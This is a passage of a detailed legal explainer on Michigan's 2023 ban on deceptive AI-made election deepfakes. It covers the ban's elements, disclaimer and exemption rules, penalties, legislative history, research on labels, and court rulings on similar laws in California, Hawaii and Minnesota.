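# Michigan's 2023 ban on deceptive election deepfakes

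## What the ban prohibits, what it exempts and how it is enforced

A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Since February 13, 2024, section 932f of the Michigan Election Law (the ban) has made it a crime to distribute certain deepfakes in the 90 days before an election unless they carry a disclaimer. Its sponsor was State Representative Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat from East Lansing who chaired the House Elections Committee.

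Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the ban on November 30, 2023, in a package of four bipartisan measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Curbs AI Election Deepfakes Ahead of Key 2024 Races* (2023). The disclosure law, the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 263* (2023), requires labels on paid political ads made wholly or substantially with AI. *Act No. 264* (2023) defines artificial intelligence, *Act No. 265* (2023) contains the ban, and *Act No. 266* (2023) adds repeat violations of the ban to the state's sentencing guidelines. Legislators tied the bills together so that the ban could not take effect without the definition, or the definition without the disclosure law. The compiled statutes that the Michigan Legislature issued in October 2025 show no amendment to the ban.

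The ban and the disclosure law are easy to confuse because both concern AI in elections and involve labels. The disclosure law applies to paid advertising all year, whether or not the ad could fool anyone, and a breach leads to a civil fine. The ban also covers unpaid distribution, but only of deceptive material near an election, and a breach is a crime. Press accounts often miss this distinction. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026), for instance, describes Michigan's laws as disclosure rules for campaign ads and contrasts them with the time-limited prohibitions in Minnesota and Texas, although Michigan has one too.

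### What counts as materially deceptive media

The ban covers "materially deceptive media", a legal term with three parts. An image, audio recording or video must meet all three.

The ban covers only media that falsely depict a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. This person, whom the ban calls the depicted individual, need not be a candidate. A fake recording of a union leader, a county clerk or a candidate's spouse can qualify. The ban apparently does not cover a fake scene with no identifiable person, such as a polling place on fire.

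The ban also requires that a reasonable viewer or listener "would incorrectly believe" that the depicted individual really said or did what the fake shows. This standard is objective, so evidence that a few credulous people were fooled would not settle whether a clip meets it.

Finally, AI must have produced the media. The ban uses the Campaign Finance Act's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that work toward human-set objectives and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real or virtual environments". Such a system must use machine and human inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models "to formulate options for information or action". This definition fits a system that recommends or decides better than one that generates images, so a defendant could argue that an image generator falls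 outside it. That argument looks weak, because accepting it would leave both the ban and the disclosure law with almost nothing to regulate.

Because of the AI requirement, the ban does not cover a video that someone slowed down or spliced with ordinary editing software, however deceptive the result. The version that the House passed would have covered such a video. It applied to any fake that relied substantially on technical means other than a human impersonator, according to *Materially Deceptive Media* (2023), a Senate staff analysis from the Michigan Legislature.

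### The four conditions

Distributing materially deceptive media is not enough for a violation. Section 932f makes it unlawful to distribute such media, or to agree with another person to distribute it, only if four conditions all hold:

1. The distributor knows that the media falsely represents the depicted individual.
2. The distribution takes place within 90 days before an election.
3. The distributor intends to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and the distribution is reasonably likely to do so.
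4. The distributor intends to change how people vote by deceiving them into believing that the depicted individual really said or did what the media shows, and the distribution is reasonably likely to have that result.

The ban prohibits distributing deepfakes, so a person who makes one and keeps it private does not violate it. The election law firm Elias Law Group warned clients in *Michigan Introduces Disclaimer Requirements on Political Ads Using AI* that even a free post on social media could violate the ban. The knowledge condition protects people who share a convincing fake because they believe it is real.

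The third and fourth conditions each require both intent and a likely effect. A malicious fake posted to an account with no followers would probably fall outside the ban because it is unlikely to have the intended effect, and even a damaging fake would fall outside it if the person who spread it had some other purpose. The harm must also fall on a candidate, so a deepfake meant only to defeat a ballot question seems to lie outside the ban, although the disclosure law expressly covers paid ads about ballot questions. A flattering fake is a closer call, since an invented endorsement that helps one candidate may harm the prospects of another.

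The Michigan Department of State's *Election Crimes Manual* (2024) describes the fourth condition too broadly, as an intent to influence the outcome of the election. Nearly everyone who distributes political material has that intent. The statute takes precedence over the manual, and it requires an intent to influence voters by deceiving them about whether the depicted speech or conduct happened.

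### The 90-day window in 2026

Michigan held two statewide elections in 2026, a primary on August 4 and a general election on November 3 (Wayne County, *August – November 2026 Election Dates*). The 90-day windows before them ran from May 6 to August 4 and from August 5 to November 3, so the ban applied for about six months without a break for a candidate on both ballots.

It is less clear which election determines the window. The time condition refers to "an election", the harm condition to a candidate in "an election" and the deception condition to electors in "an election". The section does not expressly require these to be the same election. The definition of "election" is also broad and covers federal, statewide, legislative, judicial, county and local contests and primaries.

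The gap matters because Michigan holds elections often. The League of Women Voters of Michigan's *Election Calendar* for 2026 also lists a special primary for the 35th state Senate district on February 3 and the special election on May 5, when local elections may also be held. May 5 is 91 days after the special primary and 91 days before the August primary. If any election in Michigan opens the window for every candidate, the ban applied every day from November 5, 2025 to November 3, 2026.

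On a narrower reading, the 90-day window applies only before an election in which the targeted candidate is running. A deepfake of a candidate for governor posted in March 2026 would then have fallen outside the ban, because that candidate was not on the ballot in any election held in the next 90 days. This reading better fits a law about deceiving voters, and courts often resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. But it leaves unclear whether the ban covers a clip posted in July, during the primary's window, by someone who wants to change votes in November.

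### The disclaimer

A disclaimer exempts a deepfake from the ban, even if the distributor meets all four conditions. It must inform the audience that the media "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that never happened. The statute includes a model sentence, but other wording with the same content is allowed. The disclaimer must be in the same language as the media. The other requirements vary by format, and some are stricter than those of the disclosure law.

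| | The ban | The disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Technical manipulation; the events shown did not happen | AI generated the ad wholly or substantially |
| Video | Readable text on screen for the whole video | Text on screen for at least 4 seconds, plus a spoken statement of at least 3 seconds at the beginning or end, if the video has sound |
| Audio only | Spoken clearly at the beginning and the end | Spoken clearly for at least 3 seconds at the beginning or the end |
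| Image | Clearly visible and readable text | Clear and conspicuous text |
| Size of text | At least as large as most other text | At least as large as most other text |
| Edited originals | Citation of the source of the unedited version | No such duty |

The duty to cite the original applies when someone makes the deepfake by altering an existing image, recording or video. Viewers can then, in principle, compare the two versions. Media that AI generates from scratch needs no citation.

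A campaign that follows only the disclosure law can still break the ban. Four seconds of text reading "generated by artificial intelligence" would satisfy the disclosure law's on-screen rule, but the ban requires text that stays up for the whole video and informs viewers that the events never happened. Some campaigns combine the two messages. In 2026, the news site Bridge Michigan reported on an ad by Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, in which an AI-generated version of Attorney General Dana Nessel said that AI had made the video and that it showed speech and conduct that did not occur. A spoken notice like that at the end of a video would not by itself meet the ban's requirement of visible text throughout.

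### Exemptions, and where they apply

The ban has no express exemption for satire, news media or online platforms. Compliance with the disclaimer rules is the only exception it contains. The familiar exemptions are in section 59(4) of the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*, which is part of the disclosure law. They cover:

- ads that constitute satire or parody, with no further condition;
- radio, television, cable and satellite outlets that show AI-made political material in genuine news programming, if the broadcast clearly acknowledges that the material does not accurately represent the person's speech or conduct;
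- the same kinds of outlets when someone pays them to air political ads;
- websites, newspapers, magazines and similar "distribution platforms" that routinely carry news and commentary of general interest, if they have a clear written policy that AI-made political ads need a label and give that policy to advertisers;
- businesses under the regulation of the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, and their affiliates.

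A separate clause, section 59(5) of the disclosure law, shields a distribution platform from liability for a missing label if the platform can show that it gave notice of its rules. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *Michigan Becomes the Fifth State to Require Disclosure*, a repost from the Broadcast Law Blog, calls the law's wording on online providers "not entirely clear" and predicts that many advertisers will try to pass off ordinary political ads as satire.

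The exemptions in section 59(4) do not apply to the ban, which is in a different statute. Section 59(4) begins "This section does not apply", and "this section" means section 59 of the Campaign Finance Act. The House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023), a staff analysis of the bills as the House passed them, lists the exemptions under the disclosure bill and none under the ban. Elias Law Group likewise mentions satire only in connection with disclosure. Ilana Beller of the advocacy group Public Citizen, however, treated the satire exemption as general when she told Bridge Michigan that a political deepfake that is satire or parody "will not be regulated by law". She may be right about what courts would allow under the First Amendment, but section 932f contains no such exemption.

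The ban's text suggests that its ordinary tests may still give the same speakers a good deal of protection. Obvious satire falls outside the definition because a reasonable viewer would not believe it, and a satirist who wants the audience to get the joke does not intend to deceive. A television station that plays a deepfake to expose it knows the clip is false but is trying to inform voters. A platform that hosts millions of posts will usually not know about a particular fake, and even after a candidate complains, it may know the clip is false without intending to mislead voters with it. Federal law also gives platforms a separate defense.

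This protection for satirists is less secure than an exemption. A newspaper that falls under section 59(4) only has to point to its written policy, but a satirist charged under the ban has to dispute what a reasonable viewer would think and what the satirist meant. Both are questions of fact that may go to a jury.

### One clip, three versions

Suppose Ruth Keller, a fictional candidate for governor, is on the November 2026 ballot. On October 20, a consultant for her opponent posts a realistic AI-made video of a speech Keller never gave, in which she promises a room of donors that she will close rural hospitals.

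If the consultant posts the clip without a label, the post very likely violates the ban. The AI-generated clip shows Keller, a real person in the example, saying something she did not say, and a reasonable viewer would believe it. The consultant knows it is false, the election is two weeks away, and the clear aim is to reduce Keller's vote by making people think she said it. Whether the clip is reasonably likely to cause harm and change votes would depend on evidence such as the size of its audience. The disclosure law would not apply because nobody paid to place the post.

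The consultant may post the video, however cruel it is, if readable text throughout states that it has been manipulated and that the speech never took place. If the clip was made from real footage of a Keller fundraiser, the label must also direct viewers to the unaltered source. Another user who crops out the text and reposts the clip has distributed an unlabelled version and may be liable, depending on what that user knew and intended.

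In the third version, Keller wears a villain's cape and sings about her plan while cutting a hospital in half with a chainsaw. No reasonable viewer would think this happened, so the video is not materially deceptive media and needs no disclaimer under the ban. As a paid ad, it could also rely on the disclosure law's satire exemption. In a similar real clip, which Jackson (2026) played in a radio report, AI voices of Whitmer and California Governor Gavin Newsom joke, to laughter, about getting rich off the taxpayers.

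The hard cases fall between the first and third versions. If a comedy account posted the realistic donor video as deadpan satire, without a label, the disclosure law's exemption might well cover a paid version. Under the ban, the outcome would depend on whether the account's name and the clip's tone were enough for a reasonable viewer to realize the video was fake.

### Criminal penalties

A first violation of the ban is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A violation within five years of an earlier conviction under the section is a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Under the sentencing guidelines, it is a Class E felony against the public trust, the same class as forging a signature on an absentee ballot. The guidelines are only advisory because of a 2015 Michigan Supreme Court decision, *People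 v. Lockridge*, as noted in the Senate staff analysis.

The two penalty tiers leave a gap. A second violation committed before any conviction, or more than five years after one, is not a "first violation", and the felony provision does not cover it either. A court would probably treat it as a misdemeanor, but the section does not expressly provide for it.

Under the disclosure law, a missing label is a civil infraction, which carries no jail time. The maximum fine is $250 for a first violation and $1,000 for each later one, and each ad that someone distributes or airs without the label counts as a separate violation. *Act No. 263* also requires an AI label on prerecorded campaign calls that expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate or ballot question, but knowingly omitting that label is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to 93 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both.

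Criminal enforcement of the ban falls mainly to local officials. According to the *Election Crimes Manual*, county prosecutors and police have a statutory duty to investigate alleged election crimes, and prosecutors have a duty to prosecute when they receive credible information that someone has committed one.

### Civil suits and injunctions

The ban also allows civil suits by the attorney general, the depicted individual, a candidate whom the distribution has injured or is likely to injure, or an organization that represents the interests of voters whom the media is likely to deceive. They may file in the circuit court, Michigan's main trial court, of a county where a party to the alleged violation lives or where the media could deceive and influence voters in an upcoming election, which in a statewide race could be almost any county.

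The judge must first check whether the complaint is frivolous. If it appears to be, the judge suspends the defendant's duty to respond and orders the plaintiff to explain why the case should continue. A plaintiff who fails to justify continuing loses the case, and the court may order that plaintiff to pay the defendant's costs and attorney fees and may also sanction the plaintiff's lawyer. This procedure gives some protection to people whom a campaign might sue just to wear them down.

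To win, the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the media falsely represented the depicted individual. This standard falls between the usual civil standard, that a claim is more likely true than not, and the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The section applies it only to knowledge, so the usual civil standard presumably governs intent and likely harm. The court may award costs and attorney fees to a successful plaintiff other than the attorney general.

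A plaintiff who wins gets a permanent injunction, a court order issued at the end of a case to stop doing something. The section bars plaintiffs, including the attorney general, from seeking a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. In the Keller example, she could sue on October 21, but she could not use the ban to ask a judge to halt distribution before deciding the whole case, and the election was only 13 days away.

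The section also gives no one a right to damages, so a depicted person seeking compensation for harm to their reputation has to rely on other law, such as defamation.

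## The supporters' case and how the bill passed

Tsernoglou and her allies argued in 2023 that voters deserve to know when a recording of a politician is fake, and that the state could ensure that they know without stopping anyone from making political fakes. They presented the ban as a disclosure rule with a penalty for violations.

### The case for acting before the 2024 election

At a hearing of the House Elections Committee on October 17, 2023, Tsernoglou played a recording in which President Joe Biden appeared to praise her bills. She then revealed that a friend had made it with an AI tool in about three minutes, Bridge Michigan reported. If anyone can make realistic audio that quickly, voters cannot protect themselves by listening more carefully, and deceptive recordings can come from people without a campaign's money and staff.

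Voters Not Politicians, an election reform group, made the same point with a parody ad in which former Michigan governors contradicted their own positions and cheered for Ohio State football. Its programs director, Kim Murphy-Kovalick, wanted to shock lawmakers with what the technology could already do, according to States Newsroom's *Lawmakers push forward on package addressing deepfakes in political ads* (2023).

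Supporters had fewer examples of actual harm. Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, acknowledged that deepfakes were not yet widespread in American politics but thought it "a near certainty" that they would become so unless legislators stepped in. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican from Vassar who sponsored the bill defining AI, argued that a state without a clear legal framework would be "playing catch up later".

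Supporters drew their examples from Republican campaigns and committees in the 2024 presidential race, and the ban fits some of them better than others. A video from Ron DeSantis's campaign falsely showed Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, and the ban covers that kind of invented conduct. A group supporting DeSantis cloned Trump's voice for an ad, but as The 'Gander, a Michigan news site, explained, the voice read out a social media post that Trump had really written. The Republican National Committee's AI-made ad about a second Biden term showed boarded-up shops and military patrols. Such scenes apparently fall outside the ban, and the ad disclosed its use of AI in small print.

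Weissman's forecast has had a mixed record. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) concluded that AI did not have the catastrophic effect on the 2024 election that many had predicted, but warned that the data were too poor to support firm conclusions about its actual effect.

Supporters worried that deepfakes could undermine trust in genuine recordings as well as deceive voters. In Public Citizen's *Michigan Becomes Fifth State to Regulate A.I. in Elections*, Weissman warned that deepfakes could destroy voters' ability to tell authentic material from fraud. Voters who lose that ability may dismiss a genuine recording of a real scandal. Tsernoglou connected the bills to a broader mistrust of government. After the signing, she told Michigan House Democrats (2023) that the new rules would help voters be "empowered with the truth".

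Erin Schor, the Department of State's legislative policy director, compared the bills with the "paid for by" notices on political ads and the 100-word summaries of ballot questions. The comparison is fair as to purpose, but a "paid for by" notice identifies the speaker, while the ban's disclaimer requires speakers to declare that what they are showing never happened.

Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson, who runs that department, supported the bills and also lobbied in Washington for a federal ban on deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates. She did not expect legislation to be enough, and told The 'Gander that states also needed federal money to hire staff to deal with AI and to teach voters how to spot deepfakes. The Michigan bills provided no money for this, and the House Fiscal Agency expected them to have no fiscal impact on her department.

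### Four weeks in the Legislature

Tsernoglou introduced House Bill 5144 on October 12, 2023, with 34 co-sponsors. The Republicans among them were Bierlein, Bill Schuette and Joseph Aragona. The Elections Committee approved the bill 6–0 five days later, but its two Republican members, Rachelle Smit and Jay DeBoyer, declined to vote. Smit wanted more time and more expert testimony. Tsernoglou replied that she was open to improvements, but that the Legislature had about two months to finish if the rules were to apply to the 2024 campaigns.

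Some Democrats had doubts too, mostly about the criminal penalties. Jamie Churches, a former teacher, feared that young people chasing a viral post would not grasp the consequences. Dylan Wegela wanted a clear distinction between political operatives and an "uncle Bob" making his own deepfake. Sheri Ritchie registered opposition to the bills on behalf of four conservative groups, including Pure Integrity Michigan Elections, but did not speak. The House Fiscal Agency recorded no opposing arguments in the testimony.

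Smit, a member of the conservative Freedom Caucus, argued on the House floor on November 1 that the bills could easily be abused and violated the state and federal constitutions. Tsernoglou answered that fundraising emails, mailers and yard signs already carried disclaimers. According to Kyle Davidson of Michigan Advance, she told anyone who wanted to fake an opponent's words or image to "go on and be sleazy, no one is stopping you", as long as voters knew about it.

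Her reply describes the law accurately for someone willing to use a label, but the law works as a prohibition for anyone who needs voters to be fooled, because a truthful label would stop the deception from working. Public Citizen likewise said the law "effectively bans" deepfakes around elections unless the distributor discloses the use of AI.

The House passed the bill 60–50. Michigan's *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2023) shows that four Republicans voted for it: Bierlein, Schuette, Brian BeGole and Mike Mueller. Aragona voted against it and withdrew as a co-sponsor. Schuette and Mueller then opposed the companion bill, which put repeat violations into the felony sentencing guidelines, so it passed with only two Republican votes.

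On November 9 the Senate amended the bill and passed it 20–16. All 20 Democrats and no Republicans voted for it, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2023). The House accepted the Senate's changes the same day, 61–45. Supporters and many news reports called the bill bipartisan, which is true only of its sponsors and the House vote, and barely so.

Whitmer signed the bill on November 30, and it took effect on February 13, 2024. MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265* (2023) dates the signing to December 1, but the official actions listed in Plural Policy's *HB 5144* (2023) show that the act reached the Secretary of State for filing that day.

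### How the text changed

The bill went through three main versions. The first was the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* (2023). The House passed the second, the Legislature's *Substitute for House Bill No. 5144* (2023), and the Senate's amendments produced the third.

| | Introduced, October 12 | House, November 1 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor's state of mind about falsity | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Knowledge | Knowledge |
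| What the fake shows | Speech, conduct or appearance | Speech or conduct | Speech or conduct |
| Method of production | Technical means other than a human impersonator | Same as introduced | AI |
| Who may sue | Attorney general, depicted individual, injured candidate | Also organizations representing voters likely to be deceived | Same as House version |
| Plaintiffs' legal costs | No provision | Court may award them to winners other than the attorney general | Same as House version |
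| Disclaimer | Required message, size and placement | Also in the same language as the media | Also a citation of the unedited original |

Dropping recklessness narrowed the ban most for ordinary users. Under the introduced bill, a person who shared a clip while strongly suspecting it was fake could have committed a crime, but now the person has to know it is fake. That met part of Wegela's concern, although an ordinary user who knowingly posts his own deepfake to mislead voters faces the same penalties as a campaign consultant. The House Fiscal Agency's summary still mentions recklessness in its account of civil suits, but the House had removed it from that provision too.

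Deleting "appearance" was a smaller change. The introduced bill would have covered a fake photograph that makes a candidate look frail without showing the candidate saying or doing anything, but the ban probably does not.

The Senate narrowed the ban much further when it replaced "technical means" with AI, which excluded deceptive clips made with ordinary editing software. The model disclaimer still refers to manipulation "by technical means", a phrase left over from the earlier drafts. The Senate's other amendment broadened the ban by requiring distributors who alter real footage to cite the original or lose the protection of the label.

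The House somewhat strengthened the bill's enforcement. A voters' organization can now sue even if the candidate in a deepfake chooses not to, and plaintiffs may recover their legal costs, which makes a suit easier to afford. DeBoyer, who voted against the bill, won an amendment that removed the guarantee that plaintiffs could file in the circuit court of Ingham County, home of the state capital.

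Tsernoglou's original bill already barred courts from issuing preliminary injunctions, so the lack of a fast remedy was not a concession to opponents. The House only reworded the rule so that it applies to plaintiffs instead of courts.

### Whether labels work

Tsernoglou's argument depends on viewers noticing a disclaimer and then discounting what they have just seen and heard.

Scott Babwah Brennen, Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid tested the disclaimer wording in Michigan's ban in a 2024 study for New York University's Center on Technology Policy. About 1,000 participants watched ads for fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. One disclaimer used the ban's model sentence, which states that the content has been manipulated and shows events that did not occur.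 The other followed Florida's law and stated only that generative AI had helped to create the video.

As many as 37 percent of participants did not recall seeing any language about AI. The label's design probably matters. A study described in Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* found that many viewers missed a disclaimer in small type, while larger type reduced their trust in the ad. This gives some support to the ban's rules on text size and on keeping the text visible throughout the video.

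Viewers in the New York University experiment also rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried a label. Labels on attack ads mainly hurt the attacker. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* (2024) quotes Brennen as saying that viewers rated the target above the candidate who made the ad.

Supporters of the ban can welcome this result, since it discourages campaigns from using labelled deepfakes. But it also gives campaigns a reason to leave off the label and hope nobody sues. Ratings of fictional candidates also do not establish whether viewers still believed what the ad showed.

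Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) addressed that question in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They made a deepfake in which a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched different versions and rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

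The control group averaged −0.29. People who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, and people who first read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" averaged 0.62. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the fake's effect. Across the experiments, most participants who received such a warning still relied on the video, including people who believed the warning.

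This is the best evidence against the idea that a label makes a deepfake harmless, but it did not test Michigan's rule. The warning came before the video, whereas the ban requires text throughout the video, along with a statement that the events never took place. The groups were small, with 34 people in the one that saw the deepfake after the specific warning. Clark and Lewandowsky also caution that participants judged a fictional man in a fictional story, so some may have treated the video as a clue from the experimenters. Real voters also have party loyalties and other knowledge about a candidate.

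Studies suggest that political deepfakes do real harm, but that the harm is not unique to video. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands that followed participants over three waves. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the deepfakes reduced support for their targets even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports an experiment with 443 people in which homemade deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut voting intention by up to 20 percent. However, they were not consistently more effective than the same falsehoods in plain text, which the ban does not cover.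 A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories after a full debriefing, so a thorough correction may succeed where a one-line notice does not.

The content of the label also seems to matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice telling participants that they were talking to an AI. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw the notice and by 12.6 points among those who did not, even though nearly 98 percent of the first group remembered it. Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that AI labels on written messages about policy did not make them less persuasive.

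These results weaken the case for the ban less than they first appear to. A good policy argument is still good if a machine wrote it, so readers have no strong reason to discount it. But a recorded confession is worthless as evidence once viewers know that the confession never happened. The findings do favor the ban's disclaimer, which tells viewers that the content is false, over the disclosure law's, which states only that AI generated the ad.

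Research on labels in general modestly supports the case for the bill. A synthesis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants, published by the Social Science Research Council, found that labels slightly lower the credibility of AI-generated misinformation on average, though results varied widely. Corrective information worked most consistently when people received it before seeing the misinformation, which fits Benson's request for money to educate voters.

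Warnings can also make people doubt genuine material. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a general notice that deepfakes exist, belief in the official's guilt fell even among those who then watched the genuine video. That is close to the loss of trust in authentic recordings that Weissman feared, and it is a reason to prefer labels on particular fakes to general warnings about deepfakes.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, found that false claims accompanied by ordinary, unlabelled photographs became more credible when other images carried labels. If the same holds for video, campaigns that label their deepfakes to comply with the ban could make unlabelled deepfakes more credible.

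## The free speech objection

Rachelle Smit's 2023 objection that the deepfake bills violated the Constitution looks stronger now that federal judges have ruled against similar laws in California and Hawaii.

The First Amendment gives speech about candidates its strongest protection, and a statement does not lose that protection just because it is false. In Michigan, a county prosecutor elected on a party ticket would usually decide which campaign falsehoods to prosecute. Speakers who fear a charge may also withhold borderline but lawful material. The target of a fake can deny it, reporters can check it, and other users can flag it. Critics of such laws conclude that answering a lie harms free speech less than punishing it does.

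A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts readily accept that fair elections are a compelling interest, so the cases mostly depend on whether a less restrictive law could protect them.

### Alvarez and the Ohio case

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. Prosecutors had used it against Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices refused to treat false speech as a general exception to the First Amendment and thought public ridicule had dealt with Alvarez well enough. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, reached the same result using a less demanding test. He noted that valid laws against lying, such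 as those on fraud and defamation, usually require proof of harm or apply where harm is especially likely. But he warned that prosecuting political lies is particularly dangerous, because a prosecution can change an election result.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, applied *Alvarez* to campaign speech in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). Ohio had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread false statements about a candidate to influence an election. An anti-abortion group wanted to put up a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, based on his support for the Affordable Care Act. The billboard's owner backed out after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action.

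The judges accepted Ohio's interest in fair elections but found the law poorly suited to protecting it. The law covered trivial falsehoods as well as important ones, and it applied to companies that only carried a message. It provided no way to screen out frivolous complaints early and did not guarantee a decision before the election. The judges also thought it restricted too much speech while failing to prevent much of the harm.

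Michigan's ban avoids some of these faults. Its conditions exclude trivial fakes and companies that carry an ad without meaning to deceive anyone. Judges must screen civil suits, although the section doesn't require any screening of complaints to the police. A candidate can still announce a lawsuit two weeks before an election, and the defendant may have no chance to answer it in court until after the election.

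The kind of falsehood also differs. The dispute over whether the Affordable Care Act funded abortion was about policy and how to describe it, but whether the fictional Ruth Keller gave a speech about closing rural hospitals is a question of fact. A prosecutor enforcing the ban does not have to settle a political argument, though he still has to predict whether a clip would sway voters.

Federal trial judges in Michigan must follow *Driehaus*. State courts, where a prosecution under the ban would begin, may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

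### Rulings on other states' deepfake laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two deepfake laws on September 17, 2024. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deceptive election content, and AB 2655 applied to large online platforms. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. He had posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire".

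Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against California's AB 2839 in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones. He rejected the state's comparison with defamation and fraud because the law required only that harm be "reasonably likely". He also objected that anyone who received a fake could sue over it. In his view, California had not shown that fact-checking, public education or existing law would fail.

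Mendez also thought the harm standard was too vague. For example, a fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, and the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video broke the law. Mendez's injunction protects only Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert, so reports that he struck the law down somewhat overstate his order.

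Hawaii's Act 191 is closer to Michigan's ban. The disclaimers in the two laws have almost the same wording, and both laws require a citation of the unedited original and let voters' organizations sue. The Babylon Bee challenged Act 191 with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for them on January 30, 2026, three days before the law would have applied to that year's elections.

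The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the state's expert's argument that deepfakes spread too fast and leave too lasting an impression for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert replied that this is equally true of written lies, and that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce their spread. Both thought better media literacy would help, but the state's expert objected mainly to the resources it would take. Judge Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii's lawyers also conceded that the law covered a private message to one person.

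Hawaii settled in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom. Because of the settlement, an appeals court is unlikely to review Park's reasoning.

Minnesota's law remains in force, and no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls sued there too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the law, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The judges held that Kohls had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled him to sue, because a reasonable person would not think a video labelled as parody was real. Franson had standing because she had reposted an unlabelled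 copy from Elon Musk, but she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for.

In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that Kohls had put "parody" in the title and not in the video, and that the statute makes no exception for such labels. The court denied the petition. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp. (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2024). X has also had trouble with standing. In December 2025, a judge denied it an early victory because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

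| | Michigan | California (AB 2839) | Hawaii (Act 191) | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of falsity | Actual knowledge | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Recklessness | Knows or reasonably should know |
| Intent | To harm a candidate and to change votes by deception | No intent to change votes required | None; reckless disregard of the risk is enough | To injure a candidate or influence the result |
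| Likely effect | Harm and changed votes, both reasonably likely | Harm reasonably likely | A risk of harm or changed votes | None required |
| Disclaimer on video | Throughout; as large as most other text | Throughout; as large as the largest text; open only to some speakers | Throughout; as large as the largest text | No such exception |
| Satire | No exemption | Lawful only with a label | No exemption | No exemption, but labelled parody falls outside the definition |
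| Who may sue | Attorney general, depicted person, injured candidate, voters' organization | Government, any recipient | Officials, depicted person, injured candidate, voters' organization | Officials, depicted person, injured candidate |
| Criminal penalty | Misdemeanor; felony for some repeat violations | None | Petty misdemeanor; misdemeanor for some repeat violations; felony if intended to cause violence | Crime; candidates also forfeit their nomination or office |

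FindLaw describes the mental state required by Minnesota's law as reckless disregard, whereas the Eighth Circuit quoted the standard as "reasonably should know". Michigan's standard is harder to meet than either, but the state's penalties for repeat violations are generally harsher than Hawaii's.

### How far Michigan's narrower text helps

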